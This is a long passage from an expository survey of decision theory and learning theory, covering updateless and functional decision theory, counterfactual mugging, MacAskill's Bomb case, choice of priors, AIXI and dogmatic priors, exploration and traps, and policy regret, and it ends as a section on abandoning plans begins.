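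Meacham reports a common complaint, that an agent should do what is reasonable by its current credences, not its initial ones. Part of the answer is that a strategy takes the agent's current credences as an input, so what it has learned still affects what it does. Meacham adds that the complaint begs the question if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by current credences. Both replies seem fair, but they don't address a narrower worry, that the agent compares strategies partly by how they do in situations it knows it is not in. Meacham also admits that the rule can be a poor guide for someone who will not follow it later. Under the rule, an alcoholic should go to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she expects that she would drink. This case fails condition 5, because she will not carry out the policy she chose.

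### Updateless decision theory, with and without a global policy

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) reached a similar view by thinking about computer programs. The agent is a program S that receives an input *x*, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output *y*. The world is a larger program that runs S, perhaps in several places, possibly including a predictor's simulation. The agent calculates what would happen in the larger program if S returned each possible *y* on input *x*, and picks the output with the best expected result. This became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

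An updateless agent keeps considering possibilities that its observations rule out. Usually this makes no difference to its choices, because its output on *x* has no effect in worlds where S never receives *x*. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. The agent forecasts the colour of each ball before it is drawn and wants the best average score. It never applies Bayes' rule, but its best output after each history is the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is also what an updating agent would forecast.

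Dai later changed the theory, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both versions. If *e* is a complete record of how the world programs might run, the two formulas are

UDT 1.0: EU(y) = Σₑ M(x, y, e) · U(e)

UDT 1.1: EU(f) = Σₑ M(f, e) · U(e)

In UDT 1.0, M(x, y, e) is the probability of *e* if the program returned *y* on input *x*. The agent chooses an output only for the input it has received. In UDT 1.1, the agent considers whole maps *f* from inputs to outputs, finds the best one without looking at its input, and then returns the output that map assigns to its input. M stands for whatever method the agent uses to judge the consequences of its choices, and neither version specifies how that method works.

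Dai made the change because of a game for two copies of an agent. One copy learns that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must answer A or B without communicating, and they win only if their answers differ. Under UDT 1.0, copy 1 asks what its answering A would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also answers A, then by symmetry answering B implies that copy 2 answers B, and both options lose. If it implies that copy 2 answers B, then answering B implies that copy 2 answers A, and both options win. The options tie in either case, so if both copies break ties alphabetically, both answer A and lose.

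UDT 1.1 compares four maps, two of which win. A tie between those two is harmless because the comparison doesn't use the copy's own number, so both copies choose the same map, say "A if 1, B if 2", and each follows it. UDT 1.0 can also win if M is chosen so that copy 1 expects to win with A and copy 2 expects to win with B. But this builds the right answer into M without explaining how an agent would arrive at it.

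The same weakness appears in a related game where the best policy makes the same choice whichever side of the coin the agent sees. The agent sees one side and chooses $10 or $20, but gets nothing unless a simulation of it that saw the other side makes the same choice. If the agent expects the simulation to pick $10, it should pick $10 too. Choosing $10 on each side is then best given the choice on the other, even though choosing $20 on both would earn more. A UDT 1.1 agent compares pairs of choices, one for each side of the coin, and so takes the $20.

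### Does functional decision theory need the fix?

Functional decision theory (FDT), set out by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in 2017, also has the agent treat its choice as the output of a mathematical function. Copies and good predictors compute the same function, so the agent reasons as though its choice determined their results too. *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett's Oxford thesis, simplifies the formula by omitting one of the function's inputs, the agent's observations. With that input restored, an FDT agent asks what would follow if the function returned *a* on the observations the agent has actually received. Copy 1 and copy 2 have different observations, so they compute the function on different inputs, and the formula leaves the same gap as UDT 1.0.

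Yudkowsky and Soares write in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that ranges over policies, and that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. Barnett thinks that FDT already incorporates policy selection, yet describes one form of UDT as "a policy-based, or updateless, version of FDT", which would make little sense if plain FDT were fully policy-based. Soares and Ben Levinstein have treated FDT as a generalisation of UDT. Most of this disagreement is about which version should be called FDT. The action-by-action formula needs Dai's fix, which is already part of the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer.

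When FDT recommends B in some problem, an agent may ask what would happen if FDT recommended A there instead. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report that he later published, asks whether the agent can hold fixed what FDT recommends in other problems. The two-copies game makes this question concrete, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not answer it. Supposing that FDT recommends A is also supposing something mathematically impossible, since a function has only one output for each input, and in classical logic anything follows from an impossibility. Schwarz wonders why the agent does not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses A, which is at least possible.

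### Counterfactual mugging

A good policy does not always benefit the agent carrying it out. One example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the $100.

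Let *q* be 1 if the policy says to pay on tails and 0 if it says to refuse. With a perfect predictor, the policy's value is

V(π) = ½ · 10,000 · q − ½ · 100 · q

so paying is worth $4,950 and refusing nothing. The instruction for tails appears in both terms, because the payment on heads depends on it, and that violates condition 2. An agent that updates on tails sees only the second term, where paying costs $100 and brings nothing, so it refuses. The predictor needn't be perfect either. If it is right with probability *r* whatever the agent's policy, paying is better ex ante whenever *r* is above 0.505.

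A UDT 1.0 agent already pays, since there is only one instruction to settle. A resolute agent pays if it planned to. On Gauthier's test the agent should refuse, because after tails it is $100 poorer than if it had never adopted the plan. Counterfactual mugging is a harder test than the desert because the agent knows it will never get the benefit it is paying for, whereas the traveller has already received it.

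Supporters of paying can point out that step-by-step agents would themselves have wanted to commit to it. An EDT agent would agree to pay if asked at any time before it learned the result of the toss, provided that it regards its choice as evidence about the prediction. A CDT agent would agree only if asked before the predictor had examined it, because a later commitment could not affect the prediction. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* describes the difference in terms of which problems each agent can call unfair. An updateless agent accepts any problem where its payoff depends on how it would behave given any observations, including ones it never gets. An agent that updates can object that a problem is unfair unless its payoff depends only on its behaviour given the observations it actually gets.

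### What a policy node stands for

Barnett tries to keep what is attractive about these theories without the impossible suppositions. In the causal graph for Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's policy to its act and another from its policy to the prediction. A standard CDT agent intervenes on the act, which leaves the prediction where it was. A follower of Barnett's policy-based CDT intervenes further upstream:

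EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(policy = πₐ)) · U(o)

where πₐ means being the kind of agent that does *a* in this problem. Choosing one box, Barnett writes, "also means choosing to be (indeed, choosing to have been)" a one-boxer, and the prediction is an ordinary effect of that.

On this account, an agent can take one box in Newcomb's problem and still pet the kitten in the parasite problem, because the prediction depends on its policy and the parasite does not. But a lesion or parasite that makes people want something might count as part of their policy, and Barnett concedes that where to draw the line "appears worryingly arbitrary".

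For the theory to give definite advice, the policy node must stand for something physical that exists at a particular time. Barnett proposes the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. This would be an AI system's original source code, even if that was pseudocode on a napkin, or some collection of neurons in a human. In a deterministic universe, the initial state already fixes what the agent will do, but it does not implement the agent's decision procedure, so the agent need not pretend to control it.

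The answer to a problem can then depend on where the agents came from. Suppose a professor writes an algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent that runs it. The writing on the board is the policy node for both agents, so if they play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, both cooperate. Now suppose the professor only asks each student to design an agent with their favourite decision theory, and by chance they write the same program. Each agent has its own policy node, neither node affects the other, and both agents defect. Barnett regards this dependence on origin as a gain in precision. It is also a little uncomfortable, because the second pair run the same program in the same game, so their choices are just as certain to match as the first pair's.

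When the policy is fixed also determines which observations count. In Barnett's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent may lose $5 or gain $1,000,000, depending on a coin toss. An agent that takes the tails result as given refuses to pay, while one that treats the coin as still random values paying at $499,997.50. Barnett argues for treating the coin as random and, more generally, for ignoring what the agent has learned about events between the fixing of its policy and its act. If the psychologist cheats by tossing until tails comes up, that is a different problem, and the agent does not pay. Barnett nonetheless sees "no compelling argument" for paying in the original case and relies instead on Parfit's traveller, who can make a believable promise only by ignoring having got home. This is weak support, since one can accept Gauthier's test, have the traveller pay, and still refuse the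 mugger.

Oddly, the rule also makes the agent pay if the coin fell just after a programmer finished its source code, but refuse if the coin fell just before, because that toss is outside the period the agent must ignore. The agent acts differently in the two cases even if the predictor rewards the same behaviour in both and the agent learns of the toss at the same moment.

Another difficulty is deciding how much of a policy the node should contain. Barnett considers someone offered a gym membership for $600 that is worth $550 to them. They would get $100 off if they had registered the year before, but they can't remember whether they did. If the options were complete policies, the best would be to register and then join, so they should join now, even if they almost certainly never registered. Barnett avoids this by treating policies as the same when they prescribe the same present act. The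 person then joins only if the probability of having registered is at least one half, which is sensible. But a policy then specifies only the present act, not what the agent would do in other situations. If being told "you are number 1" and being told "you are number 2" count as different decision problems, Barnett's agents have no more guidance in Dai's game than those using UDT 1.0.

### The Bomb

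In a 2019 critique of FDT, the philosopher William MacAskill described a case meant to show that following the best policy can be absurd. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because it predicted, by simulating the agent, that the agent would take Right. If it had predicted Left, it would not have put a bomb there. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. A note explains all this to the agent, who is the last person in the universe and whose actions will never be predicted again.

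Judged in advance, a policy of taking Left even on seeing the bomb has a 10⁻²⁴ probability of killing the agent, while a policy of taking Right costs $100 almost every time. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless the agent values avoiding death at more than $10²⁶, so an FDT or UDT agent with ordinary preferences takes Left even when it sees the bomb. By then it knows that Left means burning to death and that Right means living happily at a cost of $100. MacAskill thinks that an agent certain of what each option will bring should choose the better outcome, and that any theory which denies this is wrong.

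Schwarz makes the point with smaller stakes. Someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and will never be in such a position again. FDT prescribes refusing, because extremely reliable blackmailers seldom target people who would refuse. Schwarz finds this insane: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." But if ruin would cost $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only when the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. If the blackmailer wrongly targets one in ten thousand, a policy of refusing costs $100 on average, so a UDT agent would pay the $1.

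Defenders reply that critics focus on the one unlucky agent. Of a trillion trillion agents that would take Left, about one burns, while the rest are unharmed and pay nothing. Before the prediction, everyone would prefer to be this kind of agent. Schwarz grants that an engineer building an agent might well care about such averages, but denies that this settles what is rational for someone already facing the choice. He adds that the averages depend on the surroundings. If someone were punishing FDT agents, an engineer would be wise not to build one. An engineer could also get much of the benefit by changing what the agent cares about, since a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in would also seldom be blackmailed.

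Another reply questions the set-up. With a predictor this good, an agent that would take Left has more reason to suspect that the note is false, that its own eyes are mistaken, or that it is the simulation than to believe that the predictor erred. This is reasonable, but MacAskill can stipulate that the agent is sure, and the two sides will still disagree. Demski makes a more general argument of this type in *Coherent care*, a recent defence of UDT. Demski models a decision problem as a procedure that takes an agent as input and tests how well it does. If the predictor never errs, an agent that would take Left never meets the bomb, so what it would do there cannot count against it. But the predictor in Bomb does err, so this argument does not cover MacAskill's case. The remaining argument for Left is that the policy of taking it does better on average, and the critics do not accept that a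 single choice should be judged by an average.

Another of Schwarz's cases is a problem for FDT but not for every form of whole-policy choice. A man is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the son would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. This result comes from supposing that FDT's output changes for everyone who uses it, including his father. On Barnett's account, the son's policy doesn't influence his father's, so the son can stay childless.

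MacAskill has suggested that the two sides may be answering different questions, one about the best act and the other about the best policy. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* similarly recasts the advice to stick to the policy as "cooperating with your past self". Demski rejects this reconciliation, arguing that an agent is a collection of choices that serve a common purpose, so advice that sets some of those choices against others is bad advice even about the single act. This argument has some force against a theory that leaves the traveller in the desert, but less against someone looking at a bomb, who could reasonably reply that the purpose of all those choices was to stay alive.

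### Which prior, and from how early?

Someone who accepts the view must still choose which prior to judge policies by. Meacham considers the agent's first credences but finds that choice arbitrary, since there seems to be no reason to prefer the first credences to the last. A more attractive candidate is the agent's "ur-prior", the credences it ought to have with no evidence. An agent that does not know its initial credences could average over what they might have been.

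Going back that far makes the agent's choice depend on how probable other benefactors were before it had any evidence. Suppose that besides the usual mugger there might be a second benefactor, who tosses a coin and on heads gives $10,000 to anyone who would *refuse* the first. If the ur-prior gives the mugger probability *m* and the second benefactor probability *n*, a policy of paying is worth 4,950*m* and a policy of refusing is worth 5,000*n*. The agent should therefore pay only if the mugger was at least slightly more probable than the second benefactor under the ur-prior. The agent may now be certain that it is dealing with the mugger, but it has agreed not to use that knowledge. It is hard to see what would determine *m* and *n*.

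Barnett objects to ur-priors, arguing that Newcomb's problem requires reasoning from an earlier time, not from less evidence. Policy-based CDT therefore keeps what the agent knows about events before its policy was in place. A participant in the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* would have the agent reason from a later time still. On this view, the only reason to stop updating is that one expects this to help in the future, so an agent that doesn't expect to benefit might as well update. An agent that adopts the policy today would pay future muggers but refuse one whose coin it already knows landed tails. This version is the easiest to justify to someone who currently updates, but it doesn't support paying in Nesov's original case, where the request comes without warning.

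Demski considers the need for a prior a real disadvantage of UDT. CDT and EDT agents can act on their present beliefs (with causal information in the case of CDT), while a UDT agent must also be given a prior by which to judge its policies. This is a small problem for an agent designed with an explicit prior, but a larger one for an agent whose concepts change, since its early prior may not cover the things it now has to decide about.

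*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that an agent revise its prior when it thinks of possibilities it had missed, and then follow the policy it should have committed to according to the revised prior. This differs from conditioning on evidence because the agent assigns new starting probabilities to a larger set of possibilities. The proposal partly answers Binmore's complaint about plans for contingencies that nobody properly considered. But the agent has to choose the new starting probabilities after seeing what happened. Suppose it first hears of counterfactual muggers when one asks it for $100. It must then decide what probability it should have given to the coin landing heads, and to there being benefactors who reward refusal, while trying not to let the request influence its answer.

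## The third view: judge a learning rule by everything it does

People who study learning usually start with an agent that has to find out how its environment works while acting in it. They ask how well its learning rule performs over the agent's whole life, or in the long run. Such an agent seems to need a reason to experiment, which neither of the first two views includes. The best argument for treating a policy as one decision is that doing so already provides this reason.

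### A learner is already a policy

A policy chosen at the start can describe a learner whose behaviour changes with experience, because a policy takes the whole history as its input. For example, "try each restaurant twice, then go back to the better one" is a fixed policy. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that a single function can behave one way on histories shorter than 100 steps and another way on longer ones.

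Exploration means taking an action partly or wholly for what it will teach. Suppose an agent can play two machines. The known machine always pays 0.5 per play. The unknown machine is either good, in which case it always pays 1, or bad, in which case it always pays 0, and the agent thinks it is good with probability 0.4. With one play, the known machine is better, at 0.5 against 0.4. With two plays, the agent can try the unknown machine and switch if it pays nothing. That policy is worth

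0.4 × (1 + 1) + 0.6 × (0 + 0.5) = 1.1

compared with 1.0 for playing the known machine twice. Exploring costs 0.1 on the first play, but raises the expected reward of the second from 0.5 to 0.7. The calculation contains no bonus for curiosity. The information has value for the same reason that the weather forecast did.

The same method applies when exploring is dangerous. Suppose a bad machine also ends all later play with probability *q*. Over two plays, exploring is now worth 1.1 − 0.3*q*, which beats the known machine's 1 only if *q* is below 1/3. Over ten plays it is worth 6.7 − 2.7*q*, which beats the known machine's 5 if *q* is below about 0.63. A longer future justifies a larger risk because the agent has more time to profit from a good machine, but the threshold stays below 2/3 for any number of plays.

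### Planning over beliefs

To extend this to larger problems, one can treat the agent's beliefs as part of its situation. Without the trap, all that matters about the past is the probability *b* that the unknown machine is good. With *n* plays left, the agent should try it if

b · n + (1 − b) · 0.5(n − 1) > 0.5n

which simplifies to *b* > 1/(n + 1). The agent needs a probability above 1/2 with one play left, 1/3 with two and 1/11 with ten. Theorists call a problem enlarged in this way a Bayes-adaptive decision process. Each state combines the state of the world with what the agent believes about it, and backward induction over these states gives an ex ante optimal policy.

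AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, takes this to its limit. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could generate. Each environment ν has a positive prior weight w(ν), usually larger for simpler programs. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, write its choice as

π* = arg max over π of Σ w(ν) · V(ν, π)

where V(ν, π) is the reward that policy π would earn in ν. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define AIXI one action at a time instead. They average all the environments into a single mixture, and after each history AIXI takes the action with the highest value in that mixture. As in the umbrella problem, the two definitions agree on every history that the agent thinks it might meet. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it as a model of an ideal learner.

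An ideal learner of this kind may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. Each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Trying the uncertain action once, at the start, is worth 0.5875 in total, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. The agent learns nothing new from the safe action, so it never tries the uncertain one again. If the uncertain action's rewards start at step 101, the agent will miss half the available reward forever, even though giving up was the right decision by its own prior.

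### What the reduction leaves to the prior

That prior was fairly sensible. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly AIXI can behave with a worse one. Take any computable policy π and a small number ε, and let ξ be an ordinary mixture of all the computable environments, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2.

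While the agent follows π, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so its observations never change their relative weights. The normalized weights are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. Departing from π earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. If ε is 0.01, it will keep following π even when it expects only 2% of the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter give the example of predicting a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half of them right.

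This prior gives every computable environment some weight, so it does not rule out the true one. The agent also learns to predict correctly what its own policy will earn, but it never finds out what other policies would have earned. Someone who only makes predictions sees the next bit whatever they predicted, so they can learn from their errors. For prediction, changing the programming language behind the prior adds at most a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee. Deciding afresh after each observation would not help AIXI, because its updated beliefs would still lead it to follow π.

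One could object that nobody would choose such a prior, and Leike and Hutter agree that dogmatic priors should count as unnatural, but they are difficult to exclude. Requiring that AIXI's programming language be able to imitate some standard language with a short extra program is not enough, because with ε at 0.01 the language behind the dogmatic prior needs only 7 extra bits to do so. One could also require that the standard language be able to imitate AIXI's language with a short program, but then which priors are excluded depends heavily on which language counts as standard. Leaving the mixture ξ itself out of the hypotheses does not help either, because *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, extends the construction to that case by pairing each environment with a hostile twin.

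### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A prior can also omit the true environment. Most theorems about these agents assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. This is a strong assumption for an agent that is smaller than the world it lives in, and a stronger one if that world contains other agents as complicated as it is.

The agent's own future behaviour creates a version of this difficulty. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, has no model of its environment and directly predicts the reward that will follow each action. That reward depends on what AIQI does later, which depends on its later predictions. Its hypotheses must therefore include a correct account of where its own learning will lead, a requirement known as a grain of truth. Kim and Lee show how to satisfy this requirement with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers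 questions about programs that may themselves consult it.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines another gap. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop making predictions partway through, and no algorithm can exclude them all in advance. The probabilities for the next observation then add up to less than 1. The missing probability could represent a chance that the agent dies, or it could just mean that the hypothesis makes no further predictions. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has half the probability missing each time. Successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1. Always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3 under the usual formula, which counts a missing future as zero reward, but a value of 2 if the agent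 rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

The usual formula could therefore make an agent avoid an action only because one of its hypotheses has stopped making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with death. They think it is equally natural to treat missing probability as ignorance, which they represent by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Infra-Bayesian agents also use such sets, to learn when realizability fails. Treating missing probability as ignorance need not make an agent bolder, because one standard way of computing expected utility under ignorance gives the usual formula for ordinary rewards.

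### Doing well in every environment

Since so much can go wrong with a prior, one might judge learning rules without one, by fixing a class of environments and requiring a rule to do well in each of them. Requiring only that no other policy do at least as well in every environment and better in some is too weak. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy passes this test in the class of all computable environments. For any rival policy, some environment in the class gives the original policy a reward of 1 at every step from the point where the two diverge, and gives the rival no reward from then on.

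Theorists instead compare the rule with the best policy for each environment. The regret of π in environment μ over *n* steps is

R(π, μ) = max over π′ of E[total reward of π′ in μ] − E[total reward of π in μ]

The usual aim is sublinear regret, which means that the average loss per step shrinks to zero as *n* grows. In the example with two machines, the regrets are:

| Rule | If the unknown machine is good | If it is bad |
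|---|---|---|
| Never try it | 0.5n | 0 |
| Try it first, switch if it pays nothing | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5q(n − 1) |

If *q* is zero, an agent that tries the unknown machine first loses at most 0.5 in either case, however long it plays, so it doesn't have to estimate whether the machine is good. If *q* is above zero, every rule has regret proportional to *n* in at least one of the two cases. Waiting before trying the machine reduces the loss from the trap but increases the loss from missing a good machine.

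Asymptotic optimality is a more forgiving standard, which a policy meets if the gap between the best attainable future reward and its own shrinks to zero. The comparison starts from wherever the agent has ended up, so past mistakes don't count. In a trap where every action gives no reward, any behaviour is optimal. An agent that plays forever has to try the unknown machine at some point to be asymptotically optimal in both cases, even if *q* is 1. But when *q* is 1, trying it is worth 0.4 per play by the agent's prior, while leaving it alone is worth 0.5.

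Randomness also matters more under this standard. An agent never needs to randomise to be ex ante optimal, because the value of a random mixture of policies is the average of their values. But Kim and Lee cite Lattimore and Hutter's theorem that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, is sure to end up within 1/4 of the optimal value in every computable environment.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests repairing AIXI by adding an exploration method such as Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampler draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that, for any countable class of environments containing the true one, the sampler's expected shortfall from the optimal value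 goes to zero. The probability it assigns to the true environment does not shrink toward zero, so it keeps drawing that environment. When it draws an environment that wrongly predicts a higher value, it tests the prediction and discovers the error.

The actual shortfall need not go to zero, even though the expected shortfall does. In one of their examples, a Thompson sampler keeps taking a detour that loses reward, to check whether a locked path has opened. It does this less and less often but never stops. They left open whether any randomised policy could avoid this. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced one called Inq, which explores more often when it expects to learn more. If Inq looks only a bounded distance ahead, its value converges to the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment.

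This protection against a bad prior lowers the agent's earnings if the prior was good. With a single play in the two-machine example, a Thompson sampler would still choose the unknown machine 40% of the time and earn 0.46 on average instead of 0.5. Leike and colleagues give a more extreme case. One arm of a gambling machine pays 1 − ε, and one of *n* other arms pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. If *n* is 100 and ε is 0.001, an agent that stays with the first arm for 100 plays earns 0.1 less than the best arm would pay. A Thompson sampler earns about 50 less, because it tries arm after arm in search of an improvement of 0.001 per play.

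An agent that maximises an expectation under its prior can sometimes meet both standards. Suppose that, whatever the agent has done so far, some policy could take over and earn nearly the best attainable reward in every environment that still fits the history. Sunehag and Hutter prove that the agent will then eventually do equally well if it gives each environment a positive weight and maximises its expected share of the best attainable reward. The true environment keeps at least its original weight, so continuing to do badly there would lower the agent's expected share. Leike and Hutter mention a similar exception to their negative results, for agents that look further and further ahead in simple environments where every state remains reachable. These agents have enough time to explore and still collect nearly all the reward.

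### Mistakes that an agent can undo

In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) ask how forgiving environments must be for learning to succeed, with success measured by long-run average reward. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite series of actions, some policy can still reach the best long-run average. For any countable class of recoverable environments, they construct a single policy whose average reward in each of them repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to the best, though it may fall in between.

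To stay close to the best, the agent must also be able to recover quickly. Ryabko and Hutter compare a person A, who takes *k* possibly bad actions before realising how the environment works, with a person B, who acts optimally from the start. An environment is value-stable if A can catch up with B except for a loss that becomes negligible relative to *k* as *k* grows. For example, a ladder on which only the bottom rung gives a reward is value-stable if one move takes the agent from any rung to the bottom. If the agent has to climb down one rung at a time, the environment is recoverable but not value-stable. For any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best long-run average reward in all of them.

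Slow recovery can make learning impossible even if no mistake is permanent. In another of their examples, action *a* always gives a reward of 1. In the simplest environment, action *b* gives 0. In each of the others, *b* gives 2, but only once the agent has taken *a* some minimum number of times, which differs between environments, and has taken *b* more times in a row than it has taken *a* in total. The agent can always still reach the higher reward, but doing so takes roughly as long as it has already spent on *a*. To be sure of not missing it, the agent has to keep running tests of *b* that are longer than all its plays of *a* together. If the simplest environment is the real one, each such test pulls the average reward down to 1/2 or less, when the agent could have had 1, so no policy does well in every environment in the class.

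Leike and colleagues use a related condition, under which the loss from having behaved badly up to step *t* shrinks to zero as *t* grows. They prove that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret if this condition holds and the agent's discounting is suitable. An agent that discounts at a constant rate always looks about equally far ahead, so the condition would require recovery to become ever faster. The condition is more reasonable for an agent that looks further ahead as it gets older.

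These results have little bearing on worlds with real traps. For those, Ryabko and Hutter can guarantee only the long-run average reward that remains attainable no matter what actions the agent has already taken. If a trap gives no reward, the guarantee is zero.

### Why trying everything is dangerous

Cohen and colleagues prove that traps are a problem for the agents themselves, as well as a gap in the theorems. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, in the strong sense that Inq achieves, has to try every computable behaviour infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it stopped trying some behaviour after a finite number of attempts. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but gives the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. The agent would never become optimal in that environment.

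Some of those behaviours may be fatal. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. So with probability 1, the agent is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues regard losing that ability as incapacitation for a capable agent in the real world. Their theorem assumes that the true environment does not offer nearly maximal rewards forever, but they note that all existing asymptotically optimal agents explore this much even without the assumption. Kim and Lee's more recent AIQI only has to come close to optimal, but it picks a random action at a constant rate forever, which appears to expose it to the same danger.

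One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and did not test it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. A person with a reasonable prior leaves such questions unanswered, and Cohen and colleagues therefore think it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring. This seems right for jumping off buildings, but AIXI with a dogmatic prior would never try anything new for the same reason, and nothing in the agent's own calculations distinguishes the two cases.

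They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. Mentee defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so, and otherwise maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. In a small simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. But its performance is guaranteed only relative to the mentor's, and it is safe only if the mentor avoids disasters. The designer has to know enough to choose a good mentor, much as a Bayesian agent's designer has to know enough to choose a good prior.

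### Regret when the environment reacts

In the study of online learning, where an algorithm makes repeated choices against a possibly hostile opponent, researchers usually define regret in a way that overlooks traps. Let u(a₁, …, aₜ) be the reward in round *t* after the actions a₁ to aₜ. Ordinary regret compares the player's total reward with

max over a of Σₜ u(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a)

This is what the player would have earned by secretly substituting *a* in each round while the opponent went on reacting to the player's real past. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that no player could ever be in that position. They propose policy regret, which compares the player's total with

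max over a of Σₜ u(a, …, a)

so that the opponent reacts to the alternative behaviour from the beginning. The regret defined earlier for general environments is of this kind, because it lets each policy produce its own history. Suppose the agent in the two-machine example tries the bad machine and falls into the trap. Its ordinary regret is 0.5, since after the first play neither machine would have paid anything. Its policy regret is 0.5*n*.

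No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every opponent. To show this, Arora and colleagues pick an action that the player chooses first with some probability *p* > 0. Their opponent penalises the player in every later round if it started with that action. The player's policy regret is then about *p* per round, but its ordinary regret is zero because its choices after the first round make no difference.

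The player can do better if the opponent remembers only the last *m* actions. The player can then repeat each action for a block of more than *m* rounds and pass the average result to a standard algorithm as though the block were a single round. If ordinary regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, policy regret under this method grows like the number of rounds to the two-thirds power, which is sublinear. Limited memory plays the same role here as fast recovery in Ryabko and Hutter's theorem, since the opponent soon forgets the player's mistakes.

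Ordinary regret can even favour bad play. In an example from *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018), the player earns 1/2 for repeating the action it took in the last two rounds, and 1 for switching after two identical actions. If its last two actions differ, it earns nothing, whatever it does now. The best the player can do in the long run is to repeat one action forever and earn 1/2 per round. But switching in any one round would have earned 1, so its ordinary regret grows by 1/2 per round. To keep its ordinary regret low, the player has to earn next to nothing. The opponent in this example is rather contrived. The same paper proves that in a repeated game between two players pursuing their own interests, low ordinary regret does bring low policy regret if both use learning algorithms that change their behaviour only slightly in response to the other's last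 few moves.

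## Whether abandoning a plan is irrational

An agent abandons a plan when it reaches a situation it foresaw, has learned nothing that the plan did not allow for, and no longer wants to do what it planned. An agent that changes its behaviour because of what it has learned, by contrast, may still be following its original policy. A dynamically consistent agent never abandons a plan in this sense. Many economists and philosophers think that inconsistency makes an agent worse off in some way, and some conclude that only agents who maximise expected utility are rational.

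### Tastes that shift as a date approaches

Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) considers a person deciding how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time. They might look forward to champagne next September 26 because it is their birthday, which is as good a reason in January as in August. They might also care less about the champagne because it is far off, and this discount shrinks as the day approaches. Discounting for delay in this way can make people abandon their plans.

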